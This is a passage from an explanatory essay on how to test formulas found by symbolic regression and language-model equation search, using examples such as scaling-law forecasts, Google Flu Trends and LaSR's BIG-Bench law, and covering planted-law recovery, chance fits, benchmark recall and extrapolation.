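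Kahlmeyer and colleagues argue that recovering known formulas is a better test of a program than its accuracy on new data, even data from outside the original range. For large x, for example, a little noise makes x² and x² + log x impossible to tell apart. This is a good reason to choose a program by its recovery rate. But that rate is an average over 1,000 formulas, so it is weak evidence about one particular ladder, with its own sizes, gaps and noise.

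### Planting a known law

A reviewer can generate synthetic data from a known formula, with the same sample size, range and noise as the real data, and run the same search on them. This measures how often the search recovers the correct formula from data of that kind.

*On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation* (Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira, 2023) checks whether galaxy data can identify a formula that bears on a dispute about gravity. Astronomers often observe larger accelerations in galaxies than the visible matter can explain. One proposed explanation is a change to the law of gravity, which predicts how the observed acceleration should relate to the acceleration due to visible matter where both are very small. An exhaustive search of 22 million formulas, fitted to 2,696 real measurements, mostly returned formulas without the predicted behaviour. On its own, this result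 would look like evidence against the proposal.

They then generated artificial data from a formula that does have the predicted behaviour, using the real data's positions and uncertainties, and ran the search again. Fifteen wrong formulas had shorter descriptions than the true one, and the best was 6.3 nats shorter, which corresponds to odds of about 540 to 1 in its favour. Most of the top ten had roughly the right slope at the edge of the data, but only two kept it beyond the edge. The search would therefore have missed the predicted behaviour even if the proposal were true, so its result on the real data was weak evidence against the proposal.

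Desmond and colleagues add that more measurements over the same range would not have ranked the true formula first, and that a wider range would help most. The apparent conflict with the finding that enough data can overcome any noise probably arises because that finding assumes the scoring rule describes the noise correctly. Here both accelerations had errors, which the scoring rule handled only approximately. As a result, the fitted constants were slightly biased, and more data don't remove that kind of bias.

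For a scaling ladder, the test would go as follows:

1. Choose at least two laws to plant: the one the search returned, and a serious rival that gives a different forecast. Use the constants that fit the real data best.
2. Calculate each law's predictions for exactly the model sizes and token counts in the real ladder.
3. Add noise of a realistic size, estimated by training some of the models more than once.
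4. Run the original search with the same settings and the same rule for choosing one formula from the final list.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, perhaps 40 times per law, and count how often the planted form comes back.

Forty repeats are enough to detect a bad search but too few to confirm that a search is excellent. Even if all 40 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

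Planting a rival law matters because a search can be biased towards one answer. Suppose the search returns law A in 90 percent of runs when A was planted, but also in 40 percent of runs when B was planted. Finding A in the real data then favours A over B by only 9 to 4, however well A fits.

When the search misses the planted formula, the reviewer should compare the description lengths of the planted formula and the one the search returned. If the planted formula is shorter, the program failed to find it, and a longer search or a different program may help. If it is longer, the data can't identify it under that scoring rule, and more searching won't change this. The reviewer can then rerun the test with a wider range, more models or less noise to see which would fix the problem before anyone pays for the real training runs.

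It also matters whether a search that misses the planted formula returns one that is too simple or too complicated. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) tested searches on data generated from a straight line, with 10, 100 or 1,000 points and four levels of noise. PySR with default settings found the line when noise was low, but at high noise it returned complicated formulas that fitted the noise. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's program erred towards formulas that were too simple, and the resulting error was small compared with the noise. They had an interest in their own program doing well, and PySR users can change the defaults. Still, a search that returns overcomplicated formulas on planted data is likely to do the same on the real data, and such formulas tend to extrapolate badly.

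The main weakness of the test is that synthetic data are usually cleaner than real data. Desmond and colleagues found that every formula they considered fitted their synthetic galaxies much better than the real ones. They had given each point an independent error, but real points from the same galaxy share some errors. The models in a ladder can also share errors, for instance if the developer tuned the training settings on small models and reused them on large ones. Synthetic data with independent noise would then make the test too easy.

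A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If the search can't recover a planted law from clean data, we have little reason to trust the form it returns from the real data. A pass shows only that the search would probably find this law if it were true. The law's constants could still be uncertain, which would make the forecast uncertain too.

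## Ruling out chance fits and remembered formulas

A search that can recover a planted law can still return a false one that fits by luck. A candidate's score depends partly on how close the formula is to the truth and partly on how well it happens to match the noise. Choosing the highest score favours lucky matches as well as accurate formulas, so the winner tends to fit the data used to choose it better than new data. This gap grows as the search tries more candidates. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

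### How well the best random predictor fits

If you fit a straight line to 20 measurements using random numbers as the predictor, the R-squared is typically about 0.03, and it reaches 0.48 only about 7 times in 10,000. But with 1,000 independent random predictors, the chance that at least one reaches 0.48 is 1 − (1 − 0.0007)^1000, or about one half. So the best of 1,000 typically has an R-squared of about 0.48, and the best of 768,000 about 0.75. The table gives the typical best R-squared for other cases. Its last row uses the number of changes LaSR makes when searching for a single equation.

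| Random predictors tried | 20 data points | 50 data points | 100 data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 768,000 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 2.4 million | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

Real candidates resemble one another, so they amount to fewer independent tries. This reduces the risk of a chance fit only modestly, because the best random fit improves slowly as the number of tries grows. If LaSR's 2.4 million changes amounted to only 10,000 independent tries, the best random fit to 20 points would still be about 0.59. Real candidates also often have several adjustable constants, which let each one match noise better than a straight line can.

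An R-squared of 0.75 would be a poor fit on a scaling ladder, where loss falls smoothly and even a wrong law can score 0.997. Luck matters more when comparing formulas that all fit well. Suppose the standard law is true and leaves small random errors on 20 models. If a program tries 1,000 random extra terms and keeps the best, that term typically removes about 57 percent of the remaining squared error. This is more than 48 percent because fitting the law's five constants leaves fewer degrees of freedom in the errors. An R-squared of 0.990 would rise to about 0.996, and the random term would look like a real improvement to the law.

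### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two longer to appear. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They tested each of 50 million common search queries, in nine regions, as a predictor of the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, which made 450 million fits. The CDC data covered 128 weeks per region, or 1,152 points in all.

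They then ranked the queries and combined them, starting with the best. Accuracy peaked at 45 queries and fell sharply when they added the 81st, "oscar nominations". Another query in the top 100 was "high school basketball", whose season coincides with flu season. The 1,152 points held less information than that many independent points would, because all nine regions had been through the same four winters, so any query that rises every winter would match much of the data.

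Ginsberg and colleagues tested their formula on 42 later weeks of data per region, which they had not used in any earlier step. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.90 on the data used for fitting. Many reviewers would have accepted the formula on this evidence.

It then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came in spring, and Google revised it. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the revised version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and more than double the CDC's figures in early 2013. A simple model based on the CDC's numbers from earlier weeks had about a third less error. Combining that model with Google's estimates did better than either alone, so the searches contained some information.

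Google's engineers blamed the 2012–13 error on heavy news coverage, which led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues replied that this might have contributed but couldn't explain two years of high estimates. They argued that with 50 million queries and so few data points, Google was likely to pick some that had no real connection to flu. They also pointed out that Google had changed its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches, which could raise the counts without any change in illness.

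The missed spring wave fits the first explanation well, because a formula that partly detects winter will miss flu out of season. The later overestimates fit the second explanation better. But luck alone can't explain even the first formula's fit, because an accidental match would not have lasted through 42 new weeks. The formula reflected a real regularity, that some searches rise in winter along with flu, and the held-out weeks followed the same seasonal pattern.

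Some researchers replied that the problem was keeping the formula fixed rather than using search data. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) refitted a model every week on both searches and recent CDC figures, and the model's estimates were more accurate than those of Google Flu Trends. Google stopped publishing Flu Trends estimates the same year.

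### Checks for a lucky formula

The most direct check is to rerun the whole search on shuffled data. The reviewer keeps the model sizes and token counts, randomly reassigns the measured losses among them, and repeats the search with the same settings and rule for choosing a formula. The chosen formula's fit shows how well the search does when there is nothing to find. If the formula from the real data fits better than those from 99 shuffled runs, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. The reviewer doesn't have to estimate an effective number of candidates, because the shuffled runs have the same correlations and adjustable constants as the real one. The test is limited on very small datasets. Balmer's four lines have only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect fit couldn't bring the chance below about 4 percent.

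For a scaling ladder, however, this test is too easy. Shuffling destroys the link between scale and loss, so beating the shuffled runs only shows that larger models do better, which nobody doubts. A harder version assumes that the standard law is true and shuffles only what it leaves unexplained:

1. Fit the standard law and record its error on each model.
2. Enlarge the errors slightly, because the five fitted constants have absorbed some of the noise. With 20 models the increase is about 15 percent.
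3. Shuffle the errors, add them back to the law's predictions and rerun the search.
4. Repeat, and count how often the search returns a formula that beats the standard law by as much as the real winner did.

This version assumes that any error could have belonged to any model. If small models are noisier than large ones, or neighbouring models share errors, the shuffled data will differ from the real data in ways that affect the result. Neither version accounts for choices people made before the search, such as which runs to exclude. Neither would have ruled out Google Flu Trends, because its queries did rise and fall with flu during the weeks in the data.

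A reviewer should also compare the formula with simpler predictions. R-squared already measures the improvement over a constant, so the standard law is a more useful comparison, as the CDC's earlier figures were for Google's flu estimates. The standard law should be fitted as carefully as the new formula. If a search had been compared with the standard law using Hoffmann and colleagues' original, faulty constants, it could have seemed to improve on the law just by fitting it properly. Even a formula that beats the standard law can be wrong, since both may fail at larger scales.

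Held-out data gives stronger evidence because a formula can't have been fitted to its noise, but this advantage quickly weakens if the data is used to choose between formulas. With five held-out models, the best of 50 random formulas would typically reach a squared correlation of 0.90. A developer who checks every formula on several final lists against the same five models could easily make 50 comparisons. Even a single clean test provides little evidence about conditions missing from the held-out data, as Google's 42 weeks showed.

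The last remedy is to demand a better fit from a larger search. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false result by the number of tries. With 20 data points and a 5 percent risk, a single predictor needs an R-squared of about 0.20, the best of 1,000 needs 0.61, and the best of 768,000 needs 0.81. The correction is too strict when candidates are correlated, so it can reject a true formula. Description length already includes a similar penalty, because the amount it adds per node reflects how many formulas of that size exist, so a reviewer who uses it shouldn't apply the correction as well. The correction also depends on an accurate count of tries, and the search record includes only the program's, not those of other researchers who worked on the same public data.

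The shuffled-error test and a single use of untouched data are the most useful of the four for a scaling ladder. The first checks whether the improvement over the standard law could be luck, and the second doesn't rely on assumptions about the noise.

### When a language model already knows the answer

A formula can pass every check for luck even if it was in a language model's training data and the model reproduced it from the variable names. A remembered formula may still be correct, so it isn't necessarily bad for a forecast, but it is little evidence that the program can find a law that nobody has written down.

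In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found signs of recall on the Feynman equations. When they simply asked a small model for formulas repeatedly, its error fell sharply within the first few attempts, whereas a real search would be expected to improve gradually. Their own benchmark has 239 problems. For 111, they solved a Feynman equation for a different variable, as one might turn a formula for energy into one for speed. The other 128 are synthetic and combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones. In a chemistry problem, for example, an ordinary reaction rate might gain the term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. A language model proposed the terms, and two experts checked that the results were plausible.

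As a test of recall, Shojaee and colleagues also had models propose formulas from the problem description alone. The best model got 7 percent of the transformed problems right and almost none of the synthetic ones. With data, the best system found the correct formula for 31.5 percent of the transformed problems. The paper gives 28.1 percent as the best result on the synthetic problems, but that figure covers only materials science. Across all fields, weighted by the number of problems in each, the best single system got about 14 percent.

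Scores for accurate prediction have since risen a lot. *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that predicts every test point to within 1 percent on 79.1 percent of the synthetic problems and 75.7 percent of the transformed ones. The synthetic score is 96.1 percent if the worst 5 percent of test points are excluded. On that easier measure, *L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system using a small language model scored between 68 and 100 percent in the four synthetic fields but only 43.5 percent on the transformed problems.

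The correct formula is still much harder to get:

- On the transformed problems, Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2026), in *Think like a Scientist*, reached 42.3 percent by taking the best of three runs. They chose the best run by its error on the test data, which makes that data part of the selection. A single run got 35.1 percent, less than the 37.8 percent that PySR got without a language model.
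- Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*, trained the language model during the search. They got 34.2 percent on the transformed problems and between 11 and 29 percent in the synthetic fields.
- *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) reports at most 12.7 percent on the synthetic problems. It leaves out the transformed ones because they may retain clues from the models' training.

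Another language model usually decides whether two formulas match, and the papers use different judges, so small differences between these scores mean little. Shojaee and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on 94.6 percent of a sample. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* had to guard against a judge that changed the constants in the true equation. Most of these systems ran small models, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better.

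### How much the language model contributes

Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, tested whether solving the synthetic problems requires a language model's knowledge. They wrote a fixed list of at most 60 ordinary terms, such as powers, sines and exponentials of each variable, without regard to what the variables meant. A program then built a formula from the list, adding one term at a time, to a maximum of five. They then replaced the list with a language model's proposals, or added the proposals to it. In some runs they gave the model the real variable names and a description of the problem, and in others they renamed the variables x₁, x₂, etc. and removed the description.

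| Source of candidate terms | Accurate to 1 percent (% of problems) | Correct formula (% of problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 77.7 | 19.8 |
| Language model, real names | 49.8 | 8.1 |
| Language model, renamed variables | 41.1 | 2.7 |
| Fixed list plus language model, real names | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| Polynomial terms only | 27.5 | 1.6 |
| Polynomial terms plus language model, real names | 58.1 | 10.1 |

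The language model helped a great deal when the list lacked important terms but not at all when it was complete. So a high score on these problems doesn't show that a system contributed scientific knowledge, even though nobody had published the full equations before.

Li and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their system gives a small language model 33 tools for analysing data and fitting formulas. Calling the tools in a fixed order without a language model solved 77.5 percent of the synthetic problems, compared with 79.1 percent when the trained model directed their use. A much stronger model had written and revised the tools while working on these benchmark problems. Some of the tools contain textbook forms, such as the standard law for how reaction speed depends on temperature. The tools also did well on two benchmarks that played no part in their development, so they don't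 just store answers to the original problems. But much of the system's knowledge was built in before the search began, so counting the formulas tried during the search would miss it.

### Renaming the variables

Yao and colleagues' comparison also tests for recall. Removing the names and description cut accurate predictions by about a sixth and correct formulas by two thirds. *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports a similar effect on known equations for systems that change over time. With the original names, a language model fit the data almost perfectly within a few rounds, but without them its error levelled off at about one ten-thousandth of the data's variance. That error is small, but it suggests that the model had not found the exact equations.

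A drop after renaming doesn't prove that the model had memorised the formula, because names also carry general knowledge. The synthetic equations are the better evidence on this point, because their complete formulas were new and the names still helped.

A language model may still be recalling a known formula even if its performance doesn't drop when the variables are renamed. Suppose a developer gives it data from a scaling ladder with columns labelled x₁, x₂ and y, where x₁ runs from 100 million to 10 billion and y falls from 3 to 2. The model may well identify x₁ as parameter count and y as loss from these ranges, and return the standard law. The developer should therefore change the units as well as the names.

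Two further tests help detect remembered formulas. One is to ask the model for a formula without giving it any data, as Shojaee and colleagues did. If it gives the same functional form with and without the data, the data probably had little to do with the choice. The other is to generate data from a law that differs from the well-known one, such as Videau and colleagues' version with the extra exponent set to 0.4. A system that still returns the standard law when the data clearly favour the altered one is relying on memory.

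### Using knowledge openly

There is good reason to let a program use remembered formulas. Scientists use what they know, and a program that ignored a century of physics would do worse. Li and colleagues defend their textbook forms this way, as hypotheses that the data then test. A safety forecast needs a formula that predicts well, and one from the literature with a long record may be a safer choice than a new one.

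The reply is right about using prior knowledge, but the developer has to declare it, because otherwise reviewers may count the same evidence twice. A language model trained on recent text has probably read about the standard law many times. If it returns that law from a new ladder, the result looks like an independent rediscovery but may only repeat the published one. The developer should then say that the form comes from the literature and test it against the new data. If the model offers an argument for a form, reviewers can judge the argument on its merits.

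Recall can also spoil held-out data. If the final test uses published losses, the language model may have seen them, or a paper that discusses them, during training. Keeping the numbers out of the prompt doesn't solve this problem. The test data should come from training runs that finished after the language model's training data ends, or from runs whose results the developer has never published.

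## Reading the formula for its limits and its mechanism

A formula can pass the checks for luck and recall and still make absurd predictions. A reviewer can often find these in a few minutes by substituting numbers, without any new data. A good example is the scaling law that LaSR found on BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks for language models. Grayeli and colleagues used the multiple-choice tasks, which gave them 53,812 results from 55 models. They ran the search for seven hours, with 768,000 candidate formulas in play at a time, and it returned

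$$\text{score} = \frac{A}{(\text{steps}/B)^{\text{shots}}} + E$$

Here *steps* is the number of training steps, *shots* is the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the score runs from 0 to 1. The fitted constants are A = −0.0248, B = 116,051 and E = 0.3601.

### Substituting numbers

The table gives the scores that the formula predicts.

| Training steps | No examples | 1 example | 2 examples | 3 examples |
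|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.335 | 0.216 | −0.476 | −4.490 |
| 50,000 | 0.335 | 0.303 | 0.226 | 0.050 |
| 116,051 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| 500,000 | 0.335 | 0.354 | 0.359 | 0.360 |

With no examples, the prediction is the same however long the model trained, because any number to the power of zero is 1 and the formula reduces to A + E. With three examples, the formula predicts a negative score, which is impossible, for any model trained for fewer than about 47,600 steps. The predicted score also never exceeds 0.360. This would be the most dangerous fault in a safety forecast, because the formula would never predict that a model reaches a threshold of 0.5, whatever its size or training.

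The formula leaves out model size, so two models trained for the same number of steps get the same score even if one is a thousand times larger. It also leaves out batch size, the amount of data per step, so it can't account for how much data a model has seen.

Grayeli and colleagues say the law shows that extra examples greatly help models with little training and help models with more training less. With their constants, however, every extra example lowers the score of a model trained for fewer than 116,051 steps. They also warn that an even number of examples turns the rising trend into a falling one, which they attribute to most of the data having odd numbers of examples. But steps and B are both positive, so their ratio is positive when raised to any power, and it makes no difference whether the number of examples is odd or even. The warning would make sense if B were negative, so it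 may refer to another fit.

Another formula adds the number of examples to the standard scaling law by multiplying the exponent on training data by that number. This version does include model size, but with no examples the exponent is zero, so the prediction doesn't depend on the amount of training data.

A formula that fails at some extreme may still be usable. In the standard law, predicted loss grows without limit as model size approaches zero, but a model that assigned equal probability to 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8. This error is harmless because nobody needs a forecast for a model with no parameters. The BIG-Bench law, however, fails under ordinary conditions, since people often give models no examples and models vary enormously in size.

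### What the held-out error measured

None of these faults shows up in the law's score on held-out data. Grayeli and colleagues fitted four formulas to 43,049 of the results and tested them on the other 10,763.

| Formula | Fitted constants | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| LaSR's law | 3 | 0.03598 ± 0.00265 |
| Standard (Chinchilla) form | 5 | 0.03610 ± 0.00268 |
| Standard form with examples added | 5 | 0.03598 ± 0.00264 |
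| A constant | 1 | 0.09324 ± 0.01992 |

LaSR's law beats the standard form by 0.00012, less than a twentieth of the stated uncertainty. Both are typically off by about 0.19, which is large for scores between 0 and 1. Much of this error probably arises because the formulas ignore differences in difficulty between tasks. This test therefore can't detect the effect of model size, and the near tie doesn't show that size is irrelevant. Grayeli and colleagues suggest that having three constants instead of five might help the law generalise. But the search also chose the law's form from a very large number of candidates, and the number of constants doesn't reflect that freedom.

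The error reported for the constant looks wrong. LaSR's law is nearly a constant, because it predicts a score between 0.335 and 0.360 for any model that is given no examples or trained for more than 116,051 steps. It could beat a well-fitted constant by this much only if a large share of the remaining results were close to zero, which is unlikely on multiple-choice questions. A constant that missed the average score by about 0.24 would also explain the gap, so a properly fitted one might predict about as well as the law. Grayeli and colleagues call these results preliminary and say even the constant performs acceptably.

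The held-out results probably came from the same models as the training results. Grayeli and colleagues don't say how they divided the data, but 10,763 is 20 percent of 53,812, rounded up. A random draw of individual results would produce that number automatically, and holding out whole models would produce it only by coincidence. With nearly 1,000 results per model on average, a random draw would almost certainly put every model in both sets. The test would then measure how well the law predicts more results from familiar models, but a forecast is about a new model. Testing that would require holding out every result from some of the models. The 53,812 results also contain at most 55 different training lengths, so they provide much less evidence about the effect of training than their number suggests.

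### Units, spare terms and expected shapes

LaSR's final list has 15 formulas, and some of the others fail on units. Under the usual rules, which are included in the prompt used for *SymbolicLM*, only quantities with the same units can be added, and functions such as cosine and logarithm apply only to pure numbers. In one formula on LaSR's list, A − D/steps^shots, D would have to be a number of steps with one example and a number of steps squared with two, so it can't be a single constant. The chosen law avoids this by dividing steps by B.

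All ten of the longer formulas include the cosine of the number of training steps. One extra step can change this cosine substantially, so it effectively assigns each training length an arbitrary number between −1 and 1. A search can use these numbers to fit the quirks of particular models. Model size appears in some of these formulas, but only inside another cosine.

A reviewer should also simplify a formula before judging its complexity. LaSR's list includes A − B and A − C/A as separate formulas, though each is a constant. In a sample of the language model's output, Grayeli and colleagues show a formula containing θ^log(θ/θ), which equals 1 for every positive θ.

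Programs can do some of this screening. *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a filter for fluid mechanics that can reject formulas lacking an essential variable, such as the Reynolds number, which indicates whether a flow is smooth or turbulent. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that checks formulas for expected behaviour during the search, for example that friction falls as temperature rises. The program calculates bounds on a formula's values and slopes over a stated range of inputs, and rejects the formula if the bounds break a condition.

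Without these conditions, none of the search methods produced acceptable formulas in every run, and on friction data many formulas gave extreme values outside the measured range. With the conditions, the formulas behaved better there but were generally less accurate on test data from inside the range. One method did worse with the conditions on 32 of 42 problems. Kronberger and colleagues had expected accuracy to improve, and they suspect that the conditions made good formulas harder to find.

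*Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) reports a better result. Its system builds only formulas that obey rules on units and symmetry, and its error outside the training range was 0.063, against 0.162 for PySR. However, the system also uses a language model, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement. Failing these checks is a good reason to reject a formula, but passing them is weak evidence that it is right.

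### Whether a short formula is an explanation

The BIG-Bench law's faults are easy to find because it is short. Some researchers go further and treat a short formula as a form of understanding. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) compares interpretability to description length, and *VERaiPHY* (2026) says that a compact formula often extrapolates successfully. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) reviewed 16 works on finding equations from data. All of them treated short, simple expressions as interpretable, and only two also looked for physical meaning in the terms.

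Rowan and Doostan disagree with this view, and they give the example of a formula for how far a beam bends, u, under a force F:

$$u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$$

An engineer would recognise the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as the beam stiffening as it bends. The formula also implies that beyond some force, pushing harder bends the beam less, and the engineer would know not to trust it there. If F were instead hours of study and u a student's exam result relative to the average, the formula would be just as short, but it would no longer be clear what the terms mean or where they stop applying, because the engineer understood them by knowing about beams.

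For Rowan and Doostan, an equation is interpretable if it follows from basic principles, or if it is a measured part of a theory that does. By this standard, Kepler's laws of planetary motion were not interpretable until Newton derived them about 70 years later. But their simplicity made a derivation more likely, because a derivation is much more likely to end in a short formula than in a neural network with thousands of constants.

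The BIG-Bench law supports their side. Although it has only three constants and fits on one line, the people who published it misread what it implies about extra examples. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) suggests that formulas may become hard to interpret above roughly 10 or 20 nodes, and LaSR's list gives this one a complexity of 10.

### Why loss might follow a power law

A mechanism describes the process that makes the data follow a formula. It is useful to a forecaster mainly because it can indicate where the formula should stop working. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) makes this point about scaling laws, which it describes as still largely empirical.

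The most common theory attributes the power law in loss to power laws in the training data. A few words are very common and most are rare, with frequency falling roughly as a power of rank, and the same may be true of facts and skills. If a model learns the common ones first, each further gain comes from rarer material, and loss falls as a power law whose exponent depends on the data. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derived a scaling law from word frequencies for a toy model that predicts each word from only the one before. The law closely matched their experiments on real text, but a real language model is far more complicated. Some theories explain one power law by assuming another. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) notes that two earlier accounts assume a power law in a matrix calculated from the network.

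Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come from the network's design, and that the data mainly affect the other constants. Their law is

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}} + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell}$$

where D is the number of training tokens, m is the model's width and ℓ is its number of layers. Each term has its own cause:

- The data term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. As the model learns to make confident predictions, the signal it learns from shrinks as a power law.
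- The width term arises because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. A wider model has less interference.
- The depth term arises because many layers do similar work, and their errors partly average out.

The number of parameters N is roughly 12m²ℓ. The best shape keeps width and depth in a fixed ratio, so both grow as the cube root of N, and their terms combine into one proportional to 1/N^(1/3). The theory therefore predicts exponents of one third for both size and data. The corrected fit of the standard law gives similar exponents, 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data.

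The choice of theory greatly affects a forecast. Liu and Gore cite a calculation from the statistics of language that puts the data exponent between 0.14 and 0.19. Halving the loss due to limited data would then take 38 to 141 times as much data, compared with 8 times if the exponent is one third. They say the lower exponents match early training and the higher one matches later training, so each theory may hold for its own stage of training. If exponents depend on the data, a developer who changes the training text has to estimate them again.

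Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether loss can follow a power law when the data contain none. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict random walks on a randomly connected graph of about 8,000 points. The loss still followed a power law, with a squared error about 7 times smaller than an exponential's as model size varied and 24 times smaller as the amount of data varied. This is strong evidence that the data don't need to contain a power law. But when they trained on progressively simpler versions of language, the exponent for model size changed steadily, which is a problem for a theory that predicts fixed exponents. Liu and Gore's theory might be consistent with this result, since it applies only where the right predictions are confident ones.

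A derivation can also lead to the wrong formula. Liu and Gore add the terms separately, treating any interaction between them as negligible in large, well-trained models. Videau and colleagues measured an interaction between size and data, and including it improved their predictions for larger models. Their models may have been too small for the theory to apply, but a forecaster who trusted the derivation would still have chosen the less accurate formula for them.

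Theory has been more useful in *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which predicts loss throughout training as well as at the end. Bu and colleagues took the shape of the curve from convex optimisation, the mathematics of minimising bowl-shaped functions. Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, but after an initial period their training often behaves as if they did. This suggested leaving the initial period out when comparing runs. They fitted the law to models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters and predicted a 7-billion-parameter model's loss to within 0.5 percent throughout the curve they compared. The average error was 0.16 percent, against 0.71 percent with the initial period included. However, the larger model was only 1.7 times the size of the largest one in the fit, and the power law for the final loss is still empirical.

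### Whether prediction is enough

Some researchers would do without both a mechanism and a readable formula. Barkeshli and colleagues say the standard law lacks theoretical support and often fits significantly worse than other methods. They recommend using ordinary machine-learning regression instead, such as a small neural network, to estimate losses for models that fall between the ones they trained. This view has some historical support. Balmer's formula predicted new spectral lines for decades before anyone could explain it, and developers have planned training runs with scaling laws while theorists still disagree about the cause. Rowan and Doostan also accept that no formula, however simple, is guaranteed to work on new cases.

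Predicting well is enough for the job Barkeshli and colleagues describe, because the models they want to estimate fall between ones already measured. Predictive success is a weaker reason to trust a safety forecast, which usually concerns a larger model, perhaps trained on different data or in a different way. Knowing the law's mechanism might help identify which of these changes would break it, while its past success helps little. But requiring an agreed mechanism seems too strict, because that would rule out the standard law as well as machine-found ones.

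A better approach is to test a proposed mechanism's other predictions on small models. For example, Liu and Gore's theory implies that when a developer divides computation optimally, the losses from limited data, width and depth should be in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. A developer could check this on an existing scaling ladder if its models vary enough in width and depth to separate the losses from each.

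## Testing the law beyond the range it was fitted on

A forecast applies a law to conditions outside the data it was fitted on, so the most direct way to check the law is to use it to make other predictions outside that data and compare them with what happened. This works even if no one knows the mechanism, but it depends on choosing the test data carefully.

### Why a random split tests only interpolation

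Developers usually hold out a random fifth of the measurements for testing. Most models in that fifth fall within the size range of the models used for fitting, so the test measures interpolation. If a developer holds out four models at random from a ladder of 20, the chance that they are the four largest is 1 in 4,845. The power law without a floor would do very well on a random split, because it fitted a narrow ladder closely, yet its prediction of the loss at Chinchilla's size was off by 18 percent.

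Kahlmeyer and colleagues warn that random train-test splits can mislead people about whether a program has discovered anything. In their example, a polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes of a cooling object's temperatures matches them closely, but then predicts that the object will become colder than the room. A formula from PySR extrapolated better. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) makes a similar point about AI, arguing that tests of scaling laws should measure extrapolation because that is what people use the laws for.

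Three tests come closer to a real forecast, in increasing order of difficulty:

1. Fit the law to the smaller models and predict the largest.
2. Fit the law to earlier generations of models and predict later ones.
3. Publish the forecast before the result exists.

### Holding out the largest runs

*Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) shows how much the choice of held-out data matters. Its law describes models that match search queries to documents, across five model sizes and seven amounts of training data.

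| Held-out data | Average error |
|---|---|
| One amount of training data at a time | 2.77% |
| One model size at a time | 3.28% |
| Two largest sizes at the two largest amounts of data, with the fit using only smaller sizes and amounts | 4.45% |

Only the last row is pure extrapolation. In the other two, most of the held-out results fall between results used to fit the law. Yet the last row has the lowest root mean square error (0.021, against 0.041 and 0.047), probably because its measured values are smaller. A developer should therefore choose the error measure before running the test.

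A law can predict much more accurately than this, even when extrapolated further. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law for models of particle jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions, to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 operations. It then tested the law on five larger models, the largest trained with 113 times as much computation. The biggest error in predicted loss was 0.66 percent, and the average was 0.26 percent. The five models were trained after the law was fitted, so it couldn't have been adjusted to match them.

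How much error is acceptable depends on what the forecast is for. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and tested it on models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error rose from about 5 percent to about 8 percent, which the paper describes as a clean transfer. An error of that size may be acceptable when deciding whether to collect more data, but it would be far too large for a threshold forecast, since the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 1.3 percent.

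A law can also be less accurate for some models than its average error suggests. Videau and colleagues held out the 112 runs that used the most compute in a dataset called Farseer and refitted each law to the rest. Their law with the extra exponent had an average error of 0.60 percent on the held-out runs, against about 2.3 percent for the standard law. The standard law's error was highest, at 3.47 percent, for models with a nearly optimal balance of size and data, which are the ones a developer would most want to predict. For those models, fitting a separate power law at each ratio of data to size gave a slightly lower error than the new law (0.77 against 0.88 percent), but a developer can't use such laws to choose the ratio.

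*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for a pattern in a law's prediction errors, because errors that all go in the same direction suggest that the formula is missing something. If the predictions are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 percent too high for three successively larger models, the average error is small, but the error for the next larger model will probably be greater.

### How machine-found formulas extrapolate

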